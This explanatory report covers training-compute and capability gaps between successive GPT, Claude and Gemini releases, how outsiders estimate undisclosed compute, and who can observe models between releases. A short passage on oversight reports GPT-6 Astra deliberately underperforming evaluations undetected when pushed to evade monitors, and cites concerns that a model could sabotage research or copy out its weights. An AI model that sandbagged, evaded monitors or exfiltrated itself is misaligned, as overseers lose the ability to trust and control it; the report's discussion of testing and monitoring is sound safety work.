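# Compute and capability gaps between successive frontier AI models, and what happens unseen between releases

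## What separates two released models

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose AI system close to the limit of what anyone can build at the time. A handful of companies make them. OpenAI makes the GPT series, Anthropic makes Claude and Google makes Gemini, and each brings out a new version every few months. A release is a model version that the developer makes available outside the company, either to the public or to selected customers. Between releases, developers keep the training, the versions their staff use at work, and sometimes models that never go on sale inside the company.

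Outsiders therefore see only a series of separate releases. A generation gap is the difference between two released models, either in the computation that went into them or in what they can do. Its size depends on which two models are compared. If the series improved at each step, the gap between GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra is larger than the gap between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, though either could be called "the jump to GPT-6".

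### From pre-training to release

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 after developing it in the usual order, starting with pre-training, which is usually the longest stage. A model starts as a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, with arbitrary values. The training software feeds in a passage of text, and the model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The software then adjusts the weights slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. In its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a filing required by EU law, OpenAI ticked the box for more than 10 trillion tokens of text, the highest option on the form, and reported using images, audio and video as well. Pre-training produces a base model, which can continue almost any text but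 does not yet behave like an assistant.

Training compute is the number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used in the final training run, excluding earlier experiments. Each operation is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 GPUs, the chips that do this arithmetic, at its Stargate site in Texas, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*. Converting that chip count into FLOP would also require knowing how long the chips ran and how much of that time they spent on useful work. Because the totals are enormous, people compare them in orders of magnitude. One order of magnitude is a factor of ten and two are a factor of a hundred, so half an order of magnitude is a little over three times as much compute. Effective compute also counts better methods. It is training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency since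 a reference date, or the compute that the older methods would have needed for the same performance.

Post-training is all the training that comes after pre-training, and it turns the base model into a usable product. Much of it is reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and the software adjusts the weights to make the behaviour in the better attempts more likely. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report that accompanied the model, describes how the company uses this method to train models that write out a long chain of thought before they answer. Developers also use post-training to teach a model what to refuse. For example, OpenAI built Astra's rules for users under 18 into this stage. A developer can run post-training again on the same base model and sell the result as a new model, so several releases can share one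 base model. OpenAI evidently planned for later versions, because it wrote that its EU summary would also cover "all subsequent releases in the model lifecycle".

Throughout both stages the developer saves checkpoints, which are copies of the weights at a given moment. A checkpoint lets training resume after a machine failure instead of starting over, but it is also a working model. Anyone who has access to it or steals a copy can load it, ask it questions, test it for dangerous skills or train it further for another purpose. For that reason OpenAI encrypted Astra's checkpoints and tightened the controls on who could open them.

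Developers also test models before release, and OpenAI had to run some of Astra's tests before its own staff could use the model. In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. Soon afterwards, OpenAI determined that Astra might reach the Critical level for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework, a scale of dangerous capabilities. A model at that level, given the right tools and access, can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI responded with what it calls blocking alignment evaluations, which test how far a model does what its developer intends and block any version that fails from internal use.

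Internal deployment means that a developer uses a model internally for real work before releasing it to the public, or without releasing it at all. This can last weeks or months. OpenAI first restricted the use of Astra, then made it more widely available to staff as a coding agent, a program that writes and runs code with little supervision. Monitoring software tracked Astra's actions and chain of thought and paged people who could stop the work.

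The release came last, and it was also staged. OpenAI gave Astra first to a limited set of organisations and promised it to paying ChatGPT users "over the coming days". It had earlier slowed the launch to add safety tests, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The stages of development overlap. OpenAI reported that its web crawl for Astra ran until about May 2026 but that it collected some training data as late as 6 August, four weeks before the model went on the market. The filing does not list which stage used the August data, though late post-training is the most likely guess.

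### Why a version number is no unit

A generation is one or more releases that the developer presents as a major step, usually by giving them a new whole number. No rule ties that number to an amount of compute or skill. In 2026, for example, OpenAI's flagship releases were GPT-5.5 on 23 April, GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June (as a limited preview), GPT-6 Astra on 3 September and GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. The intervals were nearly equal, at 64, 69 and 75 days, but the version number rose by 0.1, 0.4 and 0.2.

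OpenAI made some of the largest claims for the smallest increment, GPT‑5.6 Sol. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), the company's announcement, calls Sol "a next-generation model" in its title. In *GPT-5.6*, the blogger thezvi quotes the company calling it "a step function better than GPT-5.5" and agrees. By most accounts, then, Sol was a substantial improvement. The best clue to whether it was also a new underlying model comes from the EU filings.

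Every provider of a general-purpose model has to publish a summary of its training content on a common template. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the summary is mainly meant to help copyright holders and others exercise their rights. One line of the template covers whether the model depends on earlier models. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) states that GPT-5.5 "is not a modification or a fine-tune of a prior model". A fine-tune is an existing model with some further training. There may be no such answer for Sol. AI Accountability Lab's *GPT-5.6 Luna* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the lab, a research group that grades these filings, found a summary for Luna, the cheapest model in the GPT-5.6 family, but none for Sol or the mid-priced Terra. The lab lists Luna as a new model.

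The missing summary would make sense if Sol shared a base model with GPT-5.5, since OpenAI's filing for GPT-5.5 also covers later releases in that model's lifecycle. This is only a hint, because OpenAI may just have been slow with Sol's summary. Version 1 of the GPT-5.5 summary is dated 29 July, three months after the model went on the market.

GPT-6 Astra has a new whole number and, by OpenAI's account, a new underlying model. OpenAI's filing for Astra includes the same sentence about not modifying a prior model. The launch announcement, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, describes "a new generation of intelligence" and credits combined work on pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment. But a new model does not need a new whole number. OpenAI made the identical declaration about GPT-5.5 and, before that, in its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026). The filings also give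 little indication of the size of the step from GPT-5.5 to Astra, because OpenAI selected the top size range for text data for both, and that range has no upper limit.

OpenAI marketed GPT-6.2 Astra largely on efficiency. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* promises better professional work, coding and computer use "at lower cost", and IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that the standard price per token is 20% lower than GPT-6 Astra's. Either further post-training of GPT-6 Astra's base model or a new base model that is cheaper to run could produce a result like that, and the announcement does not show which it was. GPT-6.2 Astra was also the first model OpenAI released that met its High threshold for AI self-improvement, the capacity to speed up AI research, according to the system card quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. GPT-6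 Astra had not met that threshold despite its new whole version number, so anyone who used version numbers to decide which releases to examine closely would have chosen the wrong one.

The same name can also refer to several models, or to several versions of one model. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 describes a family of three models, Sol, Terra and Luna. In a footnote to the Astra announcement, OpenAI adds that the GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT's chat mode differs slightly from the one developers and business users get. In August 2026, OpenAI published a separate safety document for an updated model in ChatGPT that was still called GPT-5.6. In the Astra system card, OpenAI warns that the scores it lists for older models may come from later versions than the ones it launched, so the score reported for GPT-5.6 Sol can change after release.

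Comparing models requires units that do not depend on how companies name them. Compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Two measures of capability are widely used. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines results from many benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) into one score per model. The other measure is the time horizon, used by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that a model completes at a stated success rate. A model with a time horizon of two hours at 50% succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled human two hours.

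### Who can look between releases

Between two releases, a model might acquire a dangerous ability, such as breaking into well-defended networks, or a goal its developer never intended, without anyone outside the developer finding out. Some researchers hope that such things would first appear in a weak but noticeable form. For example, a model might succeed at one break-in out of fifty, or lie so clumsily that a person reading its logs spots it. Whether early signs must appear is disputed, and even if they do, someone has to look while they are still weak. If a skill went from clumsy to reliable in three weeks of training, a developer who tested every few days would probably see it grow, but someone who tested every ten weeks could easily find nothing in one test and the full skill in the next.

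The time before release matters because a model can do harm without ever going on sale. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, published in January 2025, argues that tests before sale suit products such as cars and toys, which mainly endanger their buyers. Before a powerful AI model is released, a thief can steal its weights or an employee can secretly misuse it. A model with unintended goals could also sabotage research or copy its own weights out of the company during internal use, and METR thinks some such risks could arise during training. METR still considers testing before release necessary, but wants developers to test earlier as well, at the latest before staff use a model widely.

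The developer has by far the best view of a model between releases. Its staff can run any test on any checkpoint at any time, with the safeguards off, and can read the chain of thought. They will not test every checkpoint, since each round of tests takes time and compute. Tests can also miss capabilities. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected. OpenAI stresses that this happened largely under instruction, and that Astra broke security and safety restrictions less often than GPT-5.6 Sol in its other tests.

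Invited evaluators see much less, because they test only the few versions that the developer chooses to give them. For Astra, OpenAI lists alignment evaluations by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and by Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour. The security firm Gray Swan worked with OpenAI on attacks that hide malicious instructions in web pages and other material the model reads. METR, which has done such outside testing, objects to a system that rests on "closed-door pre-deployment testing by a few select organizations" and would like developers to disclose more about unreleased models.

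The public sees only releases. OpenAI's flagship line had four between April and November 2026, all with safeguards on. In tests without those safeguards, experts found that Astra could use previously unknown flaws to run code of its choosing in hardened web browsers. The version that OpenAI put on sale in September refuses to write even a proof-of-concept exploit, a short program that demonstrates that a flaw is real. A customer who wanted to examine the ability that had put Astra at the Critical level would therefore have had to rely on what OpenAI and its invited evaluators chose to publish.

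## How outsiders estimate undisclosed training compute

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google rarely publish the training compute of their frontier models, so most available figures are estimates. Many come from Epoch AI, whose database covers more than 3,700 models. When a developer reports its compute, Epoch uses that figure. Otherwise, it prefers to calculate compute from the model's size and training data. Its second choice is to estimate from the chips used and how long they ran. If it knows too little for either method, it infers compute from test scores. Each method involves more guesswork than the one before. Compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), and 2e25 FLOP means a 2 followed by 25 zeros.

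### Counting operations from size and data

The standard formula is C ≈ 6ND, where C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters (the model's weights), and D is the number of tokens the model processes during training, including repeats.

Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* explains where the 6 comes from. In the forward pass, which runs a token through the model, the chip multiplies a number by each weight and adds the result to a running total, for two operations per weight. To learn from the token, the software then runs a backward pass through the layers. At each layer, it calculates how to change the weights and how much of the error to pass back to the layer before. Each calculation takes about as many operations as the forward pass, so the backward pass adds four operations per weight.

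OpenAI's GPT-3, for example, had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens. Multiplying the two numbers together and then by six gives 3.15e23 FLOP, and *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) lists 3.14e23. The number of parameters alone would be a poor guide to training compute. Alibaba's Qwen3-8B has less than a twentieth of GPT-3's parameters but trained on 36 trillion tokens, which comes to 1.7e24 FLOP, more than five times GPT-3's total.

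In a mixture-of-experts model, some of the weights are split into blocks called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. N in the formula should therefore count only the parameters active per token, as it does in *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data. If a model has 1 trillion parameters but uses 100 billion per token, counting all of them would make the estimate ten times too high.

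When a developer keeps a model's parameter count (N) secret, outsiders can sometimes learn a little about it from how fast the model runs. To produce a token, the chips have to read every active weight from memory, which limits their speed. SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip industry, calculated that eight of Nvidia's H100 chips could not run an ordinary 1-trillion-parameter model at 33 tokens per second. It estimated that GPT-4 had more than 1 trillion parameters, yet OpenAI was serving it at human reading speed on older A100 chips. The firm explained this by saying that GPT-4 used only some of its parameters for each token.

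That still leaves the number of active parameters unknown, and for a model like GPT-6 Astra, the developer has published neither N nor an exact D. OpenAI reported in its EU filing that Astra's text data exceeds 10 trillion tokens. By the formula, this means at least 6e24 FLOP for every 100 billion active parameters.

### Chips, time and utilisation

The hardware method multiplies the number of chips by the time they ran, their peak speed and their utilisation, which is the share of peak speed that goes into useful training operations. Utilisation is always well below 100%, because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and from each other. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the guide to its database, gives 30% to 50% as typical for large training runs.

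GPT-4 is the usual example. In 2023 a description of how OpenAI had trained it leaked online, and Metaverse Imagen's *GPT-4 Tokens* reproduces part of it: about 25,000 A100 chips, running for 90 to 100 days at 32% to 36% utilisation. Nvidia rates the A100 at 312 trillion operations per second for 16-bit numbers. The calculation with the middle values is:

- 25,000 chips × 3.12e14 FLOP per second = 7.8e18 FLOP per second at peak
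- 95 days = 8.2 million seconds, which gives 6.4e25 FLOP at peak speed
- 6.4e25 × 0.34 = about 2.2e25 FLOP

The lower ends of the leaked ranges give 1.9e25 and the upper ends 2.4e25. The leaked total is 2.15e25, and Epoch AI lists 2.1e25 in its table of large models. These figures are close largely because they rely on the same kind of second-hand information, so they should not count as independent confirmation.

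The leak also included figures of about 1.8 trillion parameters and 13 trillion training tokens for GPT-4, which allow a check of its internal consistency. If every parameter were active, 6ND would give 1.4e26 FLOP, more than six times the hardware figure. The two methods agree only if GPT-4 used about 280 billion parameters per token, roughly one in six. That is plausible for a mixture of experts, but a well-informed person could also have fabricated figures that agree.

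The reliability of this estimate is partly a matter of judgement. In its guide, Epoch uses GPT-4 as an example of its lowest confidence grade, "Speculative", meaning a 90% interval that extends by a factor of 31 in either direction. For an estimate of 2.1e25, that interval would run from about 7e23 to 6.5e26. But the grade describes whichever of compute, parameters or data Epoch knows least well, so the compute figure may be more certain than the grade implies. The range of 1.9e25 to 2.4e25 is surely too narrow, since it assumes that the leak was right.

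For most models, outsiders don't even have a leak to work from. *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising* (2025) was able to establish the GPU-hours (chips multiplied by hours) used in training for only 26% of the models in Epoch's database. Outsiders can sometimes get a rough number of GPU-hours by dividing the training cost by the hourly rental price of a chip. Anthropic's comments suggested that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train. From this, Epoch estimated that training used between 1.1e25 and 1.0e26 FLOP, a ninefold range.

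The size of a developer's data centre is an even rougher guide to training compute. Lee (2025), *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta could complete 23 training runs the size of GPT-4's every month. A company can use that capacity for one enormous run, many experiments or serving customers, so it only sets an upper limit on the compute used to train any one model.

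### Working backwards from benchmark scores

Even when a developer discloses almost nothing about a model, the model's test scores are public. Models trained with more compute generally score higher, so Epoch estimates compute from the scores. It starts with models whose compute it knows, such as Meta's Llama 3 family, and fits an S-shaped curve relating compute to score for each benchmark. For a model whose compute is undisclosed, it finds the compute that matches the model's score on each curve and takes the median across all the benchmarks as its estimate.

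Epoch tested this method by hiding the known compute of some models and estimating it from their scores. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with 90% of errors between factors of 1.1 and 5.0. For DeepSeek-V2, Epoch estimated 4.6e24 FLOP, but the true figure was 1.0e24. The estimate for the largest Llama 3 model was closer, at 2.6e25 FLOP compared with a true 3.8e25.

An average error of 2.2 is small enough to tell whether a model is nearer 1e24 or 1e26, but the gap between two consecutive releases may be no larger than that error. For example, Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4o from this method is 3.8e25, and its separate analysis of OpenAI's spending used a range of 1e25 to 5e25 for the same model.

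The method also assumes that the undisclosed model turned compute into performance about as efficiently as the known ones. Developers keep finding better training methods, so a newer model may reach the same score with less compute, in which case the curve will overstate its compute. Epoch tried to limit this error by using only reference models at least as efficient as Llama 3. It gave no estimate for Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro, which came out later than the models it had estimated this way.

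Compute estimates inferred from benchmark scores can't be used to show that more compute made a model better, because that reasoning is circular. Epoch tells users of its database to leave these estimates out of any study of how benchmarks and compute relate. Likewise, if two successive models differ in estimated compute only because one scored higher, the compute gap adds no information beyond the scores.

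### Why reinforcement learning makes this harder

All of these methods work best for a model that gets nearly all its compute in pre-training. Until around September 2024, developers spent about 100 times as much compute on pre-training as on post-training, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). They then found ways to put much more compute into reinforcement learning, which produced "reasoning models" that work through a problem at length before answering.

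In 6ND, D is the amount of text the model trains on. During reinforcement learning, the model generates its own text by attempting each task many times. Generating a token takes a forward pass, or about 2 operations per active parameter, and training on it takes about 6 more. To estimate this compute, an outsider would need to know how many attempts the model made, how long they were and how many the developer used for training. Even a complete description of the pre-training data would not include these figures.

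Hardware-based estimates are less reliable when training includes reinforcement learning, because chips run less efficiently while the model is generating text. In an analysis of AI companies' spending on research and training, Epoch AI assumed 15% to 35% utilisation for pre-training but only 5% to 20% for reinforcement learning. The same chips running for the same number of days could therefore do half as many useful operations, or fewer, if the developer spent most of the time on reinforcement learning. The chip count and the dates don't show how the time was divided.

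An outsider who assumed the usual utilisation would then overestimate the compute, and so would one who relied on benchmark scores. Epoch estimates that reasoning techniques let a developer reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pre-training compute, though it calls this a rough number that varies by benchmark. A curve fitted to older models would greatly overestimate a reasoning model's training compute. Reasoning models also use more compute when they answer, which raises their scores further. Epoch therefore refuses to estimate the training compute of models such as OpenAI's o1 from benchmarks.

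GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, shows how uncertain these estimates still are. Epoch concluded that OpenAI had taken a smaller model than GPT-4.5 and scaled up post-training as far as it could. Going further would have required more time, experiments or high-quality training tasks than OpenAI had, and it was under competitive pressure to release a model soon. Epoch allowed for post-training compute of anywhere from 10% to 200% of pre-training compute. Its median estimate of the total was 5e25 FLOP, and it thought the true figure was probably below 1e26.

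Given that post-training range, total compute could be anywhere from 1.1 to 3 times the pre-training compute, an almost threefold difference. Conversely, a total of 5e25 could mean 4.5e25 of pre-training and a little post-training, or 1.7e25 of pre-training and twice as much post-training. These models would be developed very differently, and most of the second model's training would happen in the stage that outsiders understand least.

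### How little the GPT-6 Astra disclosure settles

OpenAI was fairly open, by recent standards, about the hardware for GPT-6 Astra. It disclosed the number of GPUs at its Texas site and that Astra was its largest training run so far. But in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman declined to discuss internal details when asked about Astra's size, its architecture and whether it was a new pre-trained model. OpenAI's launch page lists scores and prices but no parameter count or FLOP total, and no outside organisation appears to have published a compute estimate.

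The chip type came from the supplier. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used* (2026) quotes Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, describing the hardware as "~100K+ Nvidia Grace Blackwell NVLink72". The article takes this to mean server racks, but each rack holds 72 GPUs, so 100,000 racks would hold 7.2 million. OpenAI's own count shows that Huang must have meant GPUs. He had a reason to advertise, since The Next Web (2026) reports that Nvidia invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February. Still, the claim is believable because Quantum Zeitgeist's *OpenAI Adds 3GW Compute Capacity in Last 90 Days Alone* places the same family of chips at the same site for the training of GPT-5.5.

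*What Carries Forward?* (2026), a paper on how much developers disclose about pre-training, has a hardware item that requires the type and number of chips used for a particular model. Together, the two companies supplied both. The paper scores the compute of the final run separately, which makes sense because calculating FLOP from the chips takes three more numbers.

The length of the training run is uncertain. *GPT 6*, an unofficial page that tracks the model, guesses that training began around January 2026 and that pre-training ended around July, or roughly 180 days. GPT-4 may have needed only 90 days. The GPUs' peak speed is also uncertain because it depends on the number format, and OpenAI has not announced which it used. A Grace Blackwell GPU manages about 2.5e15 operations per second with 16-bit numbers and twice that with 8-bit numbers. Utilisation is unknown too, so the table below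 takes its lowest and highest utilisation figures from the two ranges Epoch has used for pre-training, 15% to 35% and 30% to 50%.

| Assumptions for 100,000 GPUs | Duration | Peak speed per GPU | Utilisation | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 90 days | 2.5e15 FLOP/s (16-bit) | 15% | 2.9e26 FLOP |
| Middle | 120 days | 2.5e15 FLOP/s (16-bit) | 30% | 7.8e26 FLOP |
| High | 180 days | 5e15 FLOP/s (8-bit) | 50% | 3.9e27 FLOP |

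This is illustrative arithmetic, not an estimate of Astra's compute. The highest result is 13 times the lowest, even though every row uses the same number of chips. Utilisation accounts for a factor of 3.3, and duration and number format for a factor of 2 each.

The true value could also lie outside the table. "More than 100,000" GPUs has no upper limit, and OpenAI may have used that many for only part of the run. If half of the 90 days in the low case went to reinforcement learning at 5% utilisation, the total would fall to 1.9e26. The problem with the high case is that Epoch counts an 8-bit operation the same as a 16-bit one, so a developer that switches from 16-bit to 8-bit can double its FLOP figure without getting twice as much out of the training.

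Every row gives a figure more than ten times the estimate for GPT-4, so Astra very probably belongs to a larger class of training run. But outsiders can't tell from the disclosure whether OpenAI used twice or ten times as much compute as it had for some other recent model, and differences of that size are what separate neighbouring releases.

### What to include in the total

Even with full access to OpenAI's records, a estimate of training compute would depend on which operations were counted. The usual definition excludes the experiments a developer runs to decide how to set up the final run, and these can be very large. Epoch used projections reported in the press to estimate OpenAI's spending on research compute, which includes both experiments and final runs, at about $5 billion in 2024 and $9 billion in 2025. Epoch thinks GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5 when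 experiments are included, although GPT-5's final run was smaller.

It makes sense to leave out experiments when comparing finished models, because one experiment can inform several models and there is no obvious way to divide its compute among them. A total that includes experiments is more useful for judging what a company could have built between two releases, because experiments can also produce working models that outsiders don't see.

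Estimates also differ in how they count shared base models. Epoch includes a pre-trained base model's compute in the total for any model built on it, and records fine-tuning separately. *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising* counts only the fine-tuning phase for the 30 models in its sample that have a listed base model. If two releases share a base model, Epoch's method gives both a large and nearly identical total, while the paper's method gives the later release a small one. Both methods are valid, but a compute gap calculated by mixing them is meaningless.

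It is also unclear how to count compute when a developer has a large model write training data for a smaller one. Epoch asks whether the smaller model's total should include the compute used to train the larger one. The smaller model might have been much weaker without that data, which is a reason to include it. But the large model may have served many other purposes, and adding all of its training compute to the total for each model it helped would count the same operations several times. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, evidently thought the distinction mattered, because when he described the cost of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, he added that its training had not involved "a larger or more expensive model" in any way.

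OpenAI has made no such statement about Astra. Axios reports that it was the company's first model for which other models played a significant role in supervising the training, and those supervising models took compute to train and run. Brockman also told Stratechery that much of the compute goes into safety and alignment, but he didn't say whether he meant the final run or the testing around it.

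These choices affect what outsiders can learn about unreleased models from a compute figure. Suppose a developer trains a very large model, decides it is too expensive or too risky to sell, and uses it to produce data for a smaller model that it does sell. The smaller model's compute estimate will be modest, and unless the developer mentions the larger model, outsiders can't tell from that estimate that the company has a more capable system.

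## Compute steps in the GPT, Claude and Gemini series

From GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-4 in 2023, each new whole-numbered GPT model used roughly a hundred times as much training compute as the one before. OpenAI never announced this as a rule, and GPT-5 broke the pattern in 2025. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 very likely used less compute than GPT-4.5, the model it replaced.

In the table below, the GPT-4 figure and the first GPT-4.5 figure come from Epoch AI's list of models trained with at least 1e25 FLOP, compiled around mid-2025. GPT-2 and GPT-3 used too little compute to be on that list, and GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra came later.

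| Model | Year | Training compute (FLOP) | Status | Step from the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | about 1e21 | Estimated | |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 3.1e23 | Disclosed, through size and data | about 300× |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 2.1e25 | Estimated | about 70× |
| GPT-4.5 | 2025 | 6.4e25 from benchmarks, or 1e26 to 5e26 from chips | Estimated | 3×, or 5× to 23× |
| GPT-5 | 2025 | 5e25 | Estimated | 0.8×, or 0.1× to 0.5× |
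| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | Unknown | Unknown (OpenAI disclosed only the number of chips) | Unknown |

The GPT-2 figure is the roughest. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, a late-2025 article in Transformer, equates 1e27 FLOP with a million repeats of GPT-2's training run, which implies about 1e21 FLOP for a single run. This heavily rounded figure could be off by a factor of three, so the step to GPT-3 might have been anywhere from 100× to 900×. Compute grew about 21,000× over the two steps from GPT-2 to GPT-4, an average of about 145× per step. "Roughly 100×" fairly describes this, but two steps are little evidence for a rule.

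The pattern also depended on how long OpenAI waited between generations. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, a hundredfold increase takes just under three years, which is how long OpenAI took to get from GPT-3 to GPT-4. GPT-5 followed 29 months after GPT-4. On the same trend, it would have used almost 50 times GPT-4's compute, but Epoch estimates that it used 2.4 times as much.

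### How large GPT-4.5 was

Epoch suspects that OpenAI originally meant GPT-4.5 to be GPT-5. It would have broken the pattern under that name too, because even the highest estimate in the table is only 23 times GPT-4's compute. The size of the shortfall depends on which estimate is right.

The lower figure, 6.4e25, is the one Epoch inferred from benchmark scores. The higher range comes from the hardware. To estimate what GPT-4.5 cost, Epoch AI put the number of chips at 40,000 to 100,000 of Nvidia's H100s, based partly on satellite images of a Microsoft data centre in Arizona, and the length of the run at 90 to 165 days. An H100 can perform about 1e15 operations per second with 16-bit numbers. If the chips spent a third of that on useful work, the totals are:

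- Low: 40,000 chips × 1e15 FLOP per second × 90 days × 1/3 = about 1.0e26 FLOP
- High: 100,000 chips × 1e15 FLOP per second × 165 days × 1/3 = about 4.8e26 FLOP

Lockwood's *GPT 4.5* quotes OpenAI's chief system architect as saying that the company had to train the model across several clusters because no single one had enough compute, so pictures of one site could miss some of the chips. But Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told Stratechery that Astra was the company's first training run on more than 100,000 GPUs, so GPT-4.5 can't have used more chips than Epoch's upper figure. The newsletter article *OpenAI's GPT-4.5 Goes Big* suggests that GPT-4.5 used perhaps ten times as much compute as GPT-4o. Multiplying Epoch's range for GPT-4o by ten also gives 1e26 to 5e26, though the article inferred the factor of ten from a general remark by OpenAI about orders of magnitude.

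The hardware range for GPT-4.5 is more believable than the benchmark figure, because it doesn't depend on GPT-4.5 having turned compute into test scores as well as other models did. It is also the stronger reason to think GPT-5 was smaller, because the benchmark figure for GPT-4.5 is only 1.3 times the estimate for GPT-5, a difference well within the error of either.

If the hardware range is right, GPT-4.5's benchmark scores were typical of a model trained with a fraction of its compute. Extra pre-training might have started to yield smaller gains, or the discrepancy might be ordinary error, because Epoch's benchmark method can be wrong by a factor of five. The method's S-shaped curves flatten near the maximum score, so for a strong model, a slightly lower score leads to a much lower compute estimate.

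### Why OpenAI made GPT-5 smaller

Epoch's explanation starts with the fact that when post-training takes 1% of the compute, tripling it adds only 2% to the total cost, whereas tripling pre-training nearly triples the cost. Epoch judged that, with the new reasoning techniques that arrived in late 2024, tripling post-training improved a model at least as much as tripling pre-training did. To illustrate the saving, it supposes that GPT-4.5 took $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training. With the new techniques, a developer could match its performance with $20 million of pre-training and the same $2 million of post-training, about a ninth of the original total.

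The appeal of post-training doesn't explain why OpenAI didn't apply it to GPT-4.5 itself, which might have produced a still better model. Epoch points to the time and experiments required. With a larger model, each attempt at a task during reinforcement learning takes more time and compute, and so do the many trial runs developers need to find settings that work. According to Lockwood, OpenAI charged 15 times as much for GPT-4.5 as for GPT-4o for input text, and 10 times as much for output text. Prices are only a loose guide to running costs, but judging by these, each attempt would probably have cost roughly ten times as much as with GPT-4o.

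OpenAI was also in a hurry. Anthropic's models had been beating its own at coding, and people had expected a "GPT-5" as early as November 2023. Another possible motive is that a smaller model is cheaper to serve to customers, but Epoch doubts how much this mattered, because OpenAI could have trained a large model and then distilled it by training a smaller one to imitate it.

The supply of chips was another limit. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch, told Transformer that OpenAI had around 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025 and that a run of 1e27 FLOP would take at least 200,000 of them. At a third of peak speed, 200,000 H100s would need almost six months to complete that run. A hundredfold step from GPT-4, to about 2e27 FLOP, would have required about 800,000 H100s for three months, more than the company had. OpenAI also needed its chips for experiments and for serving customers, and Josh You said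 that tying up half of them for one training run "would be pretty irresponsible".

Epoch's account and the chip shortage fit together well. Both are reconstructions by outsiders, though, and OpenAI has not confirmed either of them.

### Whether pre-training had stopped paying

Some people think the same events marked the end of the scaling era. Lockwood calls GPT-4.5 "a nail in the coffin for scaling laws", the regular relationships that researchers found between a model's compute and its performance. Developers had relied on these laws to justify ever larger runs. Press reports in late 2024 supported his view, claiming that companies were gaining too little from further pre-training. You believes that OpenAI found GPT-4.5 worse at coding than one of Anthropic's smaller Sonnet models and saw this as "a big disaster".

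xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, trained Grok 4 with about 5e26 FLOP, roughly ten times Epoch's figure for GPT-5, but Transformer reports that evaluators did not find it markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. xAI may have used its compute less well than its rivals. Andrew Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University, thinks the company tried to "brute force" a result without the better training methods its rivals had worked on.

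"Returns had fallen" can mean two things, and the disagreement is mostly about which one happened. The first is that a tenfold increase in pre-training improved a model less than earlier tenfold increases had. The second is that each tenfold increase still brought the same improvement but cost ten times as much as the last, while reinforcement learning offered a similar gain for far less. Epoch's argument depends only on the second. Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former chief research officer, seems to have meant this when he wrote that pre-training "isn't dead, it's just waiting for reasoning to catch up".

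If pre-training had stopped working, developers would have had little reason to return to it after using up the post-training gains that took little compute. But if it had only become a less efficient use of compute for a while, they would return to it once post-training also needed a lot of compute. Epoch expected that point to come quickly. It cites one estimate that developers could multiply reasoning post-training by ten every four months. At that rate, a stage that starts at 1% of pre-training compute matches pre-training in eight months, and tripling it after that takes a large amount of compute.

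OpenAI went back to pre-training. In April 2026, before the release of GPT-5.5, Brockman argued that a better pre-trained model makes every later step easier because it learns faster and makes fewer mistakes in reinforcement learning. Kantrowitz, in *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, also quotes him crediting better base models for much of the improvement users noticed in December 2025. Brockman had a reason to defend large runs, since his company was spending heavily on data centres, but he also conceded a point to GPT-4.5's critics. He said OpenAI used to concentrate on raw pre-training and had since learned to consider how practical a model is to run, because reinforcement learning depends on it.

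### Did GPT-6 return to larger runs?

In September 2025, Epoch forecast that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5, but cautioned that good training data and tasks for reinforcement learning might be scarcer than it thought. A year later, OpenAI described Astra as its largest training run ever, according to Axios. The forecast was correct if OpenAI was measuring the run's size in operations and not just chips.

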